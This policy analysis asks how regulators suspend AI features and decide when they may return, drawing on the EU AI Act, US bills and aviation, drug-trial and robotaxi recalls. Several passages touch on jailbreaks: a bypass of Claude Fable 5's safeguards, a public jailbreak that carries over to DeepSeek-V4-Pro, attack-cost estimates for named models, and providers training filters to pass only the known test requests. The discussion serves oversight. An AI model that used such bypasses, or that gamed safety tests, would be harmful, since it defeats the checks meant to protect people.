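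Anthropic's announcement was more specific. The company promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with computing power and staff to help with the tests. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to share new safeguards for the government to test. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. These promises are useful, especially the early testing, which might catch a fault before hundreds of millions of people depend on the product.

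Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for a second suspension and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Even Cruise, which lost its permits immediately, could ask for a hearing. The threat of another suspension is serious for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that investors would have to consider that the government might switch off the company's models again.

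There is no report that the department has done so. On 2 September Lutnick told an interviewer that the administration trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He could have meant the three commitments, the new classifier or a more cooperative attitude.

### What the government never published

The Commerce Department's June letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Amazon's report, the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, CAISI's test results and the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments remain private. Anthropic has called for a process for blocking unsafe models that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It could help by publishing more of its own figures, starting with the rate of false positives.

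Some of this secrecy is justified. A full description of the bypass would have helped attackers while Anthropic was working on the repair, and evidence about foreign intelligence services often comes from sources that a government has to protect. But CAISI could, without revealing any prompts, have reported how many attempts its researchers made and how many succeeded. The department could also have stated the success rate it would accept.

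Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but the government had not published a way of measuring that level. Other developers have the most practical reason to complain, because they could not tell from anything the department released about the order whether their own models needed a licence, or which test a model would have to pass to get one.

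## Powers to suspend AI systems in the EU AI Act and in American bills

The Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5 under an export law, so its case depended on treating an answer sent to Toronto as an export. Newer laws and bills deal with AI directly. The EU AI Act lets national authorities and the European Commission take AI products off the market. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, and there are no reports of any authority using them to stop a product. In the United States, members of Congress have put forward three main proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model, but none has become law.

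The same four questions apply to each text: who decides, on what evidence, for how long, and what ends the measure.

### How a national authority acts under Article 79

Article 79 of the AI Act covers AI systems that present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Every EU country has a market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. Once that authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents such a risk, it follows these steps:

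1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, with particular attention to vulnerable groups.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days.
3. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority takes provisional measures. It can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country, withdraw it or recall it, and it must notify the Commission and the other countries.
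4. The Commission and the other countries have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system too.
5. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether the measure is justified. If it is not, the country must withdraw it.

A company normally gets a chance to fix its product before an authority takes it off the market. Italy did not give Luka or OpenAI that chance in 2023. The company also has the right to a hearing under the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, and it can challenge the measure in a national court. But three weeks is a long time when harmful output spreads as fast as Grok's sexualised images did. An authority facing a similar case would need to set a much shorter deadline, which Article 79 allows.

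A bigger limitation is that the authority must find a breach of the Act, and evidence that a system hurts people may not be enough. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 79 is already in force, but until those dates authorities have little to enforce against many systems beyond the Act's list of banned practices and a few transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

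Article 79 also has no procedure for lifting restrictions on a system. The measures in step 3 are provisional but have no expiry date. A company that has repaired its system can presumably ask the authority to lift the restriction, since the breach that led to it has been fixed. The article does not require anyone to test the repair, and it sets no deadline for the authority to respond.

### What the Commission can require of a model

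A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task and that companies build other products on, such as the model behind ChatGPT. The Commission supervises these models itself, through a department called the AI Office. Under Article 93 it can request three kinds of measure from a provider, where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the provider's duties under the Act, such as documenting the model;
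- measures to reduce a systemic risk, meaning the kind of large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause;
- restricting the model on the EU market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for refusing.

The Commission can use the second kind of measure only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The third kind is far more drastic but has no such requirement. The Commission would surely want an evaluation before withdrawing a model that thousands of European companies depend on, and a court would probably expect one. For the evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model.

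Article 93's provision on commitments comes closest to describing how a case ends. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Fable 5 came back in a similar way, except that the Commission would issue a formal decision. That decision would still close the case when the provider makes the promise, since the article doesn't require the Commission to wait until the measures work.

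### The draft rules for AI Office proceedings

The 2026 amendments also gave the Commission power over some AI systems, the finished products that people use. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the Commission's AI Office would normally be responsible for ChatGPT and Grok, instead of 27 national authorities. The Commission has drafted an implementing regulation that sets out detailed procedures for these cases.

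The draft covers matters such as access to the file, which lets a company see the evidence against it, and limitation periods, after which the Commission can no longer act on an old breach. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, broadly supports the draft's provisions on both. In the institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš ask for more protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment over time limits.

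The first request matters for suspensions because outsiders often find the fault, as Amazon did with Fable 5. Amazon can protect itself, but an employee or a small company that relies on the provider's software may keep quiet if access to the file would reveal who complained. The provider still needs to see the evidence to answer the complaint. The Commission could usually meet both needs by disclosing the test results and withholding the complainant's name.

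None of the Future of Life Institute's points concerns how a system returns after a restriction. The draft already covers how the Commission runs a case, so it would be a convenient place to add a procedure for applying to have a restriction lifted.

### The ban on nudification tools

After the Grok scandal, the EU added nudification tools to the AI Act's list of banned practices, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban risks the Act's highest fine, 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

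An app that exists only to undress people in photographs is an easy case because there is no reason to restore it. Image editors like Grok's are harder because most edits are harmless, so the argument will be over whether the safeguards are good enough. If an authority uses the ban to stop such a feature, the provider will want to know how far the number of undressed images of people must fall before the feature is lawful again, but nobody has published a figure.

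The ban speeds up the procedure. Other countries have 30 days instead of three months to object to a national measure against a banned practice, and the Commission has 60 days instead of six months to settle a dispute. The ban also protects people who have never used the service, whereas interim measures under the Digital Services Act depend on damage to users.

### Three American proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three American bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

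Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of these bills, on 23 July 2026, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that version as pending in a House committee. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, but Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version. The details of emergency orders given here come from the July text.

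Under that text, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with the option of renewal. The summary also mentions review, but the developer's strongest protection may be the time limit on provisional orders, since the secretary has to justify a final order within weeks or let the model return.

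The July bill had no technical safety standards of its own, and the revised bill sets no binding federal ones. It would instead require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that judges every six months whether the developer's safety practices are adequate. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends this design by arguing that standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. This is a sound argument against writing technical standards into the statute, but not against requiring every order to state what would end it, because that requirement would stay useful however the technology changed.

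King also expects competition to keep the verifiers honest, since no developer would want one known for incompetence, but a developer might prefer one known for leniency. To guard against this, the bill would let the Commerce Department withdraw a verifier's licence and have Congress's audit office report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. If these safeguards worked, a verifier would be well placed to check a repair, because it would already know the developer's systems. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so some auditors may be in place before Congress votes.

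Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, as carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent verifiers for testing. A licence at least gives a blocked developer something to apply for, as Cruise's permit did in California. Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not describe what would happen if the regulator approved a model and later wanted to stop it, as was the case with Fable 5 if Anthropic's account of its release is right.

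The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Targeted News Service dates to 2 December, goes furthest of the three. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI, the government body that tested Fable 5's safeguards, could also enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in ability.

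*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes legislation that would let the commerce secretary refuse a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous and, in an emergency, stop models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement promises due process but does not describe a hearing or an appeal, or say how a stopped model could be made available again.

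The timetable makes that omission more serious, because the emergency power would start almost immediately while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If the evaluators and the standards are among those delayed, the secretary could stop a model in the first year with no official standard for judging whether it was fit to return to use. The talks over Fable 5 began with much the same problem.

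| Text | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | What ends the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority, or the Commission if there is a dispute | An evaluation that finds a breach of the Act | No fixed period | A ruling that the measure is unjustified; no procedure for return after a repair |
| AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission | An evaluation, explicitly required only for measures to reduce systemic risk | No fixed period | No test for return; binding commitments can close a case |
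| FRONTIER Act, July text | The commerce secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable | Expiry, unless the secretary renews the order |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Assessment by independent verifiers | Until approval, for a new model | Approval; no account of how a suspended model returns |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The commerce secretary | Government tests, or serious and immediate danger in an emergency | No period announced | No condition announced |

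A fourth bill, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in the House, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems. Throttling could help with a staged return, because a company could bring a model back at, say, a tenth of its normal use and observe the results.

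### A symptom checker under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose Congress has passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and a large AI company has added a symptom checker to its chatbot. On 1 March the company updates the feature, and it starts telling people with signs of a stroke to lie down and wait until morning. By 10 March hospitals in twelve states have reported 70 patients who came in too late and suffered serious brain damage.

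The commerce secretary must first establish that the law covers the company's model. It does, because the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and this model exceeds that threshold. King points out that officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. If the maker of a small health app had trained a model below the threshold that gave the same advice, the secretary could not act against it.

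The secretary would next have to find a catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Seventy patients are enough, but the company's lawyers would argue that these were 70 separate conversations. The department could answer that the faulty update was the single incident. Even if it won that argument, the incident must also involve the model doing something on the bill's list, which begins with the development or release of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bad advice about strokes is very far from that, so the secretary probably could not make the finding, and the feature would stay on unless another authority intervened.

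Suppose Congress had put medical harm on the list and the secretary issued a provisional order on 10 March. Because an order under the bill can restrict or suspend a model's deployment, the secretary could require the company to switch off only the symptom checker. The provisional order would lapse around 24 April. A final order made that day could run until 23 July.

In May the company announces that it has fixed the feature. An inspector could check this by writing 500 descriptions of strokes, worded as a frightened relative might word them, and counting how often the feature fails to advise calling an ambulance. But PolicyRisk describes orders that end by expiring, and King's account of the emergency power includes no test that a company could pass to end one sooner. On 23 July the secretary could renew the order or let it lapse, whether or not the fix worked.

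The time limit still has some value because it would force the secretary to reconsider the case in July. Italy's order against DeepSeek had no time limit.

Article 79 applies to any system that presents a risk to health, so a European authority would not need 70 victims before it could act. It would need to find a breach of the AI Act, though, and the Act's requirements for AI in medical devices do not apply until August 2028. In December 2026 the authority would do better to use the EU's separate law on medical devices, which covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis. The company's first defence would then be the statement in its terms of use that the symptom checker does not give medical advice.

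## How aircraft, drug trials and driving software return after a halt

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against the symptom checker could lapse whether or not the company had fixed it. Older American rules for aircraft and drug trials make the end of a halt depend on the reasons for it. The aviation regulator kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had redesigned the software behind two crashes. The drug regulator must reply within 30 days when a company answers the objections that stopped its trial. Manufacturers usually repair driving software without a halt, by sending out an update while the cars stay on the road. After recent recalls by Tesla and Waymo, the road safety regulator opened inquiries into whether the updates had worked.

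### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The Federal Aviation Administration described the crashes and its response in a public summary, FAA (2020), when it let the aircraft return to service.

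Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push the aircraft's nose down. The MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit higher and farther forward. In some unusual manoeuvres this makes the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow, so Boeing added MCAS to correct it. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wings met the air. When that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

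The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 it ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure, and it told Boeing to fix the software. It relied on pilots to prevent another crash until the fix was ready. Four months later, a second crew also lost control of their aircraft and crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes had a common cause.

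It then identified seven faults and stated what a repair of each had to achieve.

| Fault | What the FAA required | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | One bad sensor must not trigger MCAS | MCAS uses two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS kept repeating its command | One command per event | New software allows only one |
| Repeated commands left pilots too little control | Pilots must keep control with basic techniques | A limit on how far MCAS can move the tail surface |
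| Crews could not manage the failure | Safety must not depend on how fast a crew reacts | The software changes, eight new or revised procedures, and training |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only with an optional display | The warning must work on every MAX | Boeing made it standard |
| A very unlikely computer fault could also move the tail surface | Safety must not depend on how fast a crew reacts | A monitor that detects and stops wrong commands |
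| A repair shop had miscalibrated a sensor on the Lion Air aircraft | Repairs must leave sensors accurate | An independent check after repairs, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft before its return |

Boeing and the FAA found the computer fault, which had not caused either crash, when they analysed the whole control system for ways it could fail. The FAA's wider review also covered wires that ran too close together, which Boeing separated. Boeing had at first concentrated on when MCAS switches on and resets. A review limited to that might have prevented a repeat of the two crashes but left another way to lose control.

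### Who checked the aircraft

The FAA made every finding of compliance itself. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full time, and it took over 60,000 hours. The agency did about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's, so Boeing did most of the testing even in this thorough review. But the FAA had the data and could test doubtful points itself, whereas Indonesia had only a letter from X when it let Grok return.

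A board of technical experts, none of whom had worked on the aircraft's original approval, separately reviewed the repairs. Several came from other government agencies. Airline pilots tried the new procedures in simulators, and regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the training with crews from different countries. The public could comment on drafts of the repair directive and the training requirements.

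The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after it had approved the new design and issued the directive, a binding list of repairs. Before flying the MAX again, airlines had to install the changes and train their pilots. The FAA also planned to inspect in person each aircraft Boeing had built during the grounding and to approve each American airline's training programme, according to its timeline (FAA, 2020). Boeing prepared a 24-hour "war room" to monitor every MAX flight, according to *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (Lincoln Daily News, 2020).

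Other countries made their own decisions because each is legally responsible for the aircraft on its register. In earlier decades they had usually followed the FAA. But the FAA had approved the original MAX, so foreign regulators had good reason to doubt its judgement about the repaired one. The FAA also had an interest in presenting its review favourably, and in its summary it is partly defending its own work. Nine foreign authorities had already joined a review of how the FAA originally approved the flight controls.

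Boeing gave all the regulators the same data, so they could disagree about the conclusions without repeating every test. Governments dealing with Grok had no shared data of this kind, and none could easily tell whether X had given another government better evidence.

### Clinical holds on drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that has begun, as FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains. A complete hold stops all work under the application, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as testing at the highest dose.

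The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* bars a company from recruiting new patients when the FDA stops a trial that is under way. Patients already in the trial must stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. South Korea's halt on DeepSeek downloads, by contrast, protected only people who had not yet installed the app.

The regulation lists the grounds for a hold in advance. They include:

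- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to the people in the trial;
- investigators who are not qualified to run it;
- a misleading, wrong or seriously incomplete description of the drug for investigators;
- too little information to assess the risks;
- in later trials, a design that clearly cannot answer the question the trial is meant to answer.

Letting AI regulators suspend a feature because they have too little information about its risks would be a considerable change. The FDA can stop a trial because the company has not shown how dangerous the drug is, without proving that it is dangerous. An authority acting under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, must find a breach. Brazil's authorities found that X had sent no technical reports on its fixes to Grok, and a rule like the FDA's would have let them suspend photo editing for that reason alone.

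The FDA has also proposed using holds against dishonesty. Its draft guidance *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002) considered a hold where an investigator had committed serious violations or submitted false information. California cited a similar ground when it suspended Cruise's permits.

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the company before it imposes a hold. It can give the order by telephone with a brief explanation, but it must send a written explanation within 30 days. The company then submits a "complete response", which addresses every issue in the order. By law, the FDA must reply in writing within 30 calendar days of receiving it, according to an FDA notice on the rule.

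Suppose the FDA stops a trial because three volunteers have developed liver damage. It asks for their test results and a lower maximum dose. On 1 March the company sends only the test results, so the FDA's 30-day deadline to respond does not start. On 10 March the company adds a new dosing plan, and the FDA has until 9 April to lift the hold or explain why it will not. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped, because the company needs the agency's permission to resume.

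The deadline thus keeps the agency from ignoring the company, without letting an unsafe trial restart by default. An overworked agency can still gain time by calling a response incomplete. But the company knows which questions it has to answer and when the agency must reply, whereas California gave Cruise no date for a reply.

People still dispute the grounds for a halt when those grounds are written down. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records that a number of commenters objected to the proposed grounds and procedures when the agency put the hold procedure into its regulations in 1987. But they could object to a specific rule before the agency used it against them.

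### Tesla's Autopilot update

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, spent more than two years investigating whether Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be on, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), but excluded many of them, for instance because another driver was at fault.

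In 211 of the crashes, a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 crashes of this type, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the driver would have seen it for at least five seconds, which is plenty of time to brake.

Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reported that Tesla recalled about 2 million cars on 12 December 2023, although it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. Tesla carried out the recall by sending an update, so owners did not have to return their cars. The update enlarged the warnings, made the attention checks stricter in some situations and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly failed them. Other drivers could use Autopilot both before and after the update.

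NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update on 25 April 2024. By then it had found 20 crashes in updated cars, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). In nine the car hit something ahead, in six it lost its grip on the road, and in five the driver had apparently switched off the steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA's test centre also compared cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was obscured, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

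Part of the remedy was optional. Tesla had added a simpler way of switching Autopilot on, so that overriding the steering would also turn off the cruise control and the driver would notice the car slowing. In cars already on the road, this setting was off by default, and NHTSA's testers found they could change it while driving.

The 20 crashes reported after the recall are weaker evidence than the tests. They occurred over four and a half months, at a rate of fewer than five a month. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, about 18 a month, so the update may have helped. But the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that already had the update. A fair comparison needs the distance driven with Autopilot before and after the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures.

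Much of the crash data also comes from Tesla. The company learns mainly about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and according to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. In August 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry because Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months late. NHTSA (2025) estimates that the reporting rules affect 2.6 million vehicles.

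The public gets even less information. In April 2025 a driver died in Missouri when a Tesla left the road with its driver-assistance system engaged. Lambert (2026) found in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* that Tesla redacted its account of the crash in the federal report, so outsiders cannot judge whether the recall update should have prevented the death.

By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures don't measure whether drivers now pay attention. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that question more than two and a half years ago, and there is no report that it has closed.

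### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's robotaxis stopped, but from September 2025 some set off again too early. The fault came from a routine software release dated 20 August, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses. The release changed how they predicted other vehicles' movements, and the software in some cars then calculated that they were in the bus's way and should move.

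Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after the repair was complete. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, Government Technology reported. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. The district was not reassured and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA could have pressed for this, but in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), it only asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to.

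By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The district was again asking Waymo to stay off the roads at those times, so the company had evidently not agreed.

A violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how harm can continue even when a repair works. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus. It then sent a remote assistant, a person who helps the cars with difficult situations, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account and comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates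 accidents.

The November fix addressed software errors that made cars move when they should have waited. It could not help when a car waited and then received bad advice from an assistant. A test of the software alone would have missed this problem, but a test with a real bus, a Waymo car and an assistant on duty might have caught it. Waymo tested its software with Austin's school buses in December, after installing the fix.

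On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports. If so, later changes may have solved the problem, though a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it.

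Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could count violations without asking Waymo. This let the district challenge the company's assurance within weeks.

Waymo handled a later fault more cautiously. In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways pending a repair and let them keep driving elsewhere. The same approach to school buses would have meant parking the cars for a few hours on school days.

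### What AI regulators could borrow

Written grounds would be the easiest of these practices to copy. Italy's data protection authority came close when it gave OpenAI nine conditions for ChatGPT, but most of them were things to install or publish. The FAA stated what each repair had to achieve, for example that one bad sensor must not trigger MCAS. Boeing could then decide how to engineer the repair, and an inspector could still test whether it worked.

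A deadline for the regulator would also work well for AI suspensions. AI companies need one more than Boeing did, because a chatbot can lose its users to a rival in a month, while an airline may fly the same model for decades. The FDA's version is suitable because it still lets the regulator refuse to lift the suspension. A shorter period might be reasonable for a small feature if the regulator has staff who can run the tests.

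The FAA's rule that safety must not depend on a crew's quick reaction can also be applied to AI features. Under that rule, the reporting tools that X first offered Malaysia would not count as a repair, even if X responded promptly to every report.

Checks after a system returns to service matter most where the first repair is likely to be incomplete, as Waymo's apparently was. These checks need evidence from outside the company, which is often easier to get for a chatbot than for a car because an inspector can open an ordinary account and send the chatbot requests.

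Other parts of these regimes fit AI less well. The FAA approved a particular design, and Boeing could not later rewrite MCAS without approval. AI providers can change their systems without approval, and Waymo's August release shows how a change in one part of a system can make a harmless feature dangerous. A regulator could repeat its tests after large updates, but someone would have to decide which updates count as large.

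Users also provoke many AI failures deliberately. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor breaks, but a person trying to use AI to undress someone in a photograph will look for a way around the repair, and can share the method once it works. A failure that is extremely rare in ordinary use may therefore become common within a day. The closest case among the older regimes is Tesla's recall over drivers misusing Autopilot. The regulator is still trying to establish whether that remedy worked.

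Many AI harms also have no accepted test. Aviation rules specify how heavy a control column must feel, but there is no agreed measure of whether Replika makes a lonely person more isolated. The lack of a test is a serious obstacle for emotional harm but a smaller one for image editing, which Reuters' reporters could test with only some photographs and a list of requests. The FDA doesn't have one test that suits every drug either. Instead, it names in each hold order the problem that the company must address.

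## What should be proved before a suspended AI feature returns

When the US Food and Drug Administration stops a clinical trial, it names the problem and judges whether the company's answer is good enough. An authority that suspends an AI feature also has to decide how much proof to require before the feature returns. It could accept a letter from the company or insist on months of testing. The table lists five possible standards, from most lenient to strictest.

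| Standard | What the authority needs before the feature returns | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Written assurance | A letter saying that the provider has fixed the fault | X's letter to Indonesia about Grok |
| Document review | Plans, policies and the provider's own test results, which officials read | Meta's compliance plan in Brazil |
| Repeat test | A pass when someone reruns the test that exposed the fault | Brazil's second round of tests on Grok |
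| Adversarial test | A failure rate below a stated limit when independent testers try to cause the whole class of failure | The American government's tests of Fable 5, though nobody published a limit |
| Staged return | A passed adversarial test, then limited use under monitoring, with a trigger that switches the feature off again | Apollo Go's return in Wuhan, though nobody published a test or a trigger |

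### The case for and against each standard

A written assurance gets a useful service back to people within days. It also commits the provider, because a company that lies to an authority can be penalised for lying, as Cruise was for its false crash report. An assurance is enough when the problem was a missing privacy notice, because anyone can check whether the notice has been published. But an honest company can be wrong about its own product. For example, X told Brazil it had blocked sexualised images worldwide, but Reuters' tests a week later contradicted that.

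Document review covers things that no outside tester can see, such as whether a company leaves people's data out of training, or which employees can turn off a filter. But an accurate document can describe a safeguard that doesn't work. Luka told the Italian authority that Replika had a cooling-off period, and it did, but users could bypass it by opening a private browser window.

A repeat test costs little, and the provider can hardly dispute its relevance. It can also catch flaws that persist in a new model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, reported that a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But the provider knows which requests will be tested, so it can train a filter to recognise those and ignore similar ones.

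In an adversarial test, skilled people try to produce the harm in any way they can, much as real misusers would. The result depends on the testers' skill and budget. The British government's AI Security Institute found that AI agents' measured abilities change when evaluators let the agents use more computing power. A pass therefore means only that a particular team failed to produce the harm with the resources it had. A limit stated in advance protects the provider, since officials can't ask for more once the provider has passed.

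Before a suspended feature returns, an authority could require proof that its safeguards would withstand an attacker who spends a set amount, say $50,000. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break.

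A staged return deals with failures that testers miss. The feature returns to a small group first, and if failures exceed an agreed number, it is switched off again without a new investigation. A quick shutdown is technically feasible. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. A provider could probably switch off a public feature about as fast, since it also runs on the provider's own computers.

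The most serious objection is that the trial stage exposes people to harm. With image editing, those people would be the women in the photographs, who never agreed to take part. Monitoring also costs money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 percent to the computing power it needs. If the trigger counts complaints, a rival or a prankster could also provoke enough failures to shut the feature down. An authority could avoid this by counting failures only in its own regular sample of requests.

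### What a clean test proves

Suppose an inspector sends 300 forbidden requests to a repaired image editor, and it refuses them all. If the editor's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1 percent, that chance is only about 4.9 percent, so the inspector can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent. At that confidence level, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, so she needs about 3,000 clean tests to support a rate below 0.1 percent.

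If one test fails, supporting the same 1 percent limit on the failure rate takes about 470 tests instead of 300. The assessment also has to account for retakes, because a provider whose editor fails 1 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of at least one clean pass if it can take the 300-request test ten times.

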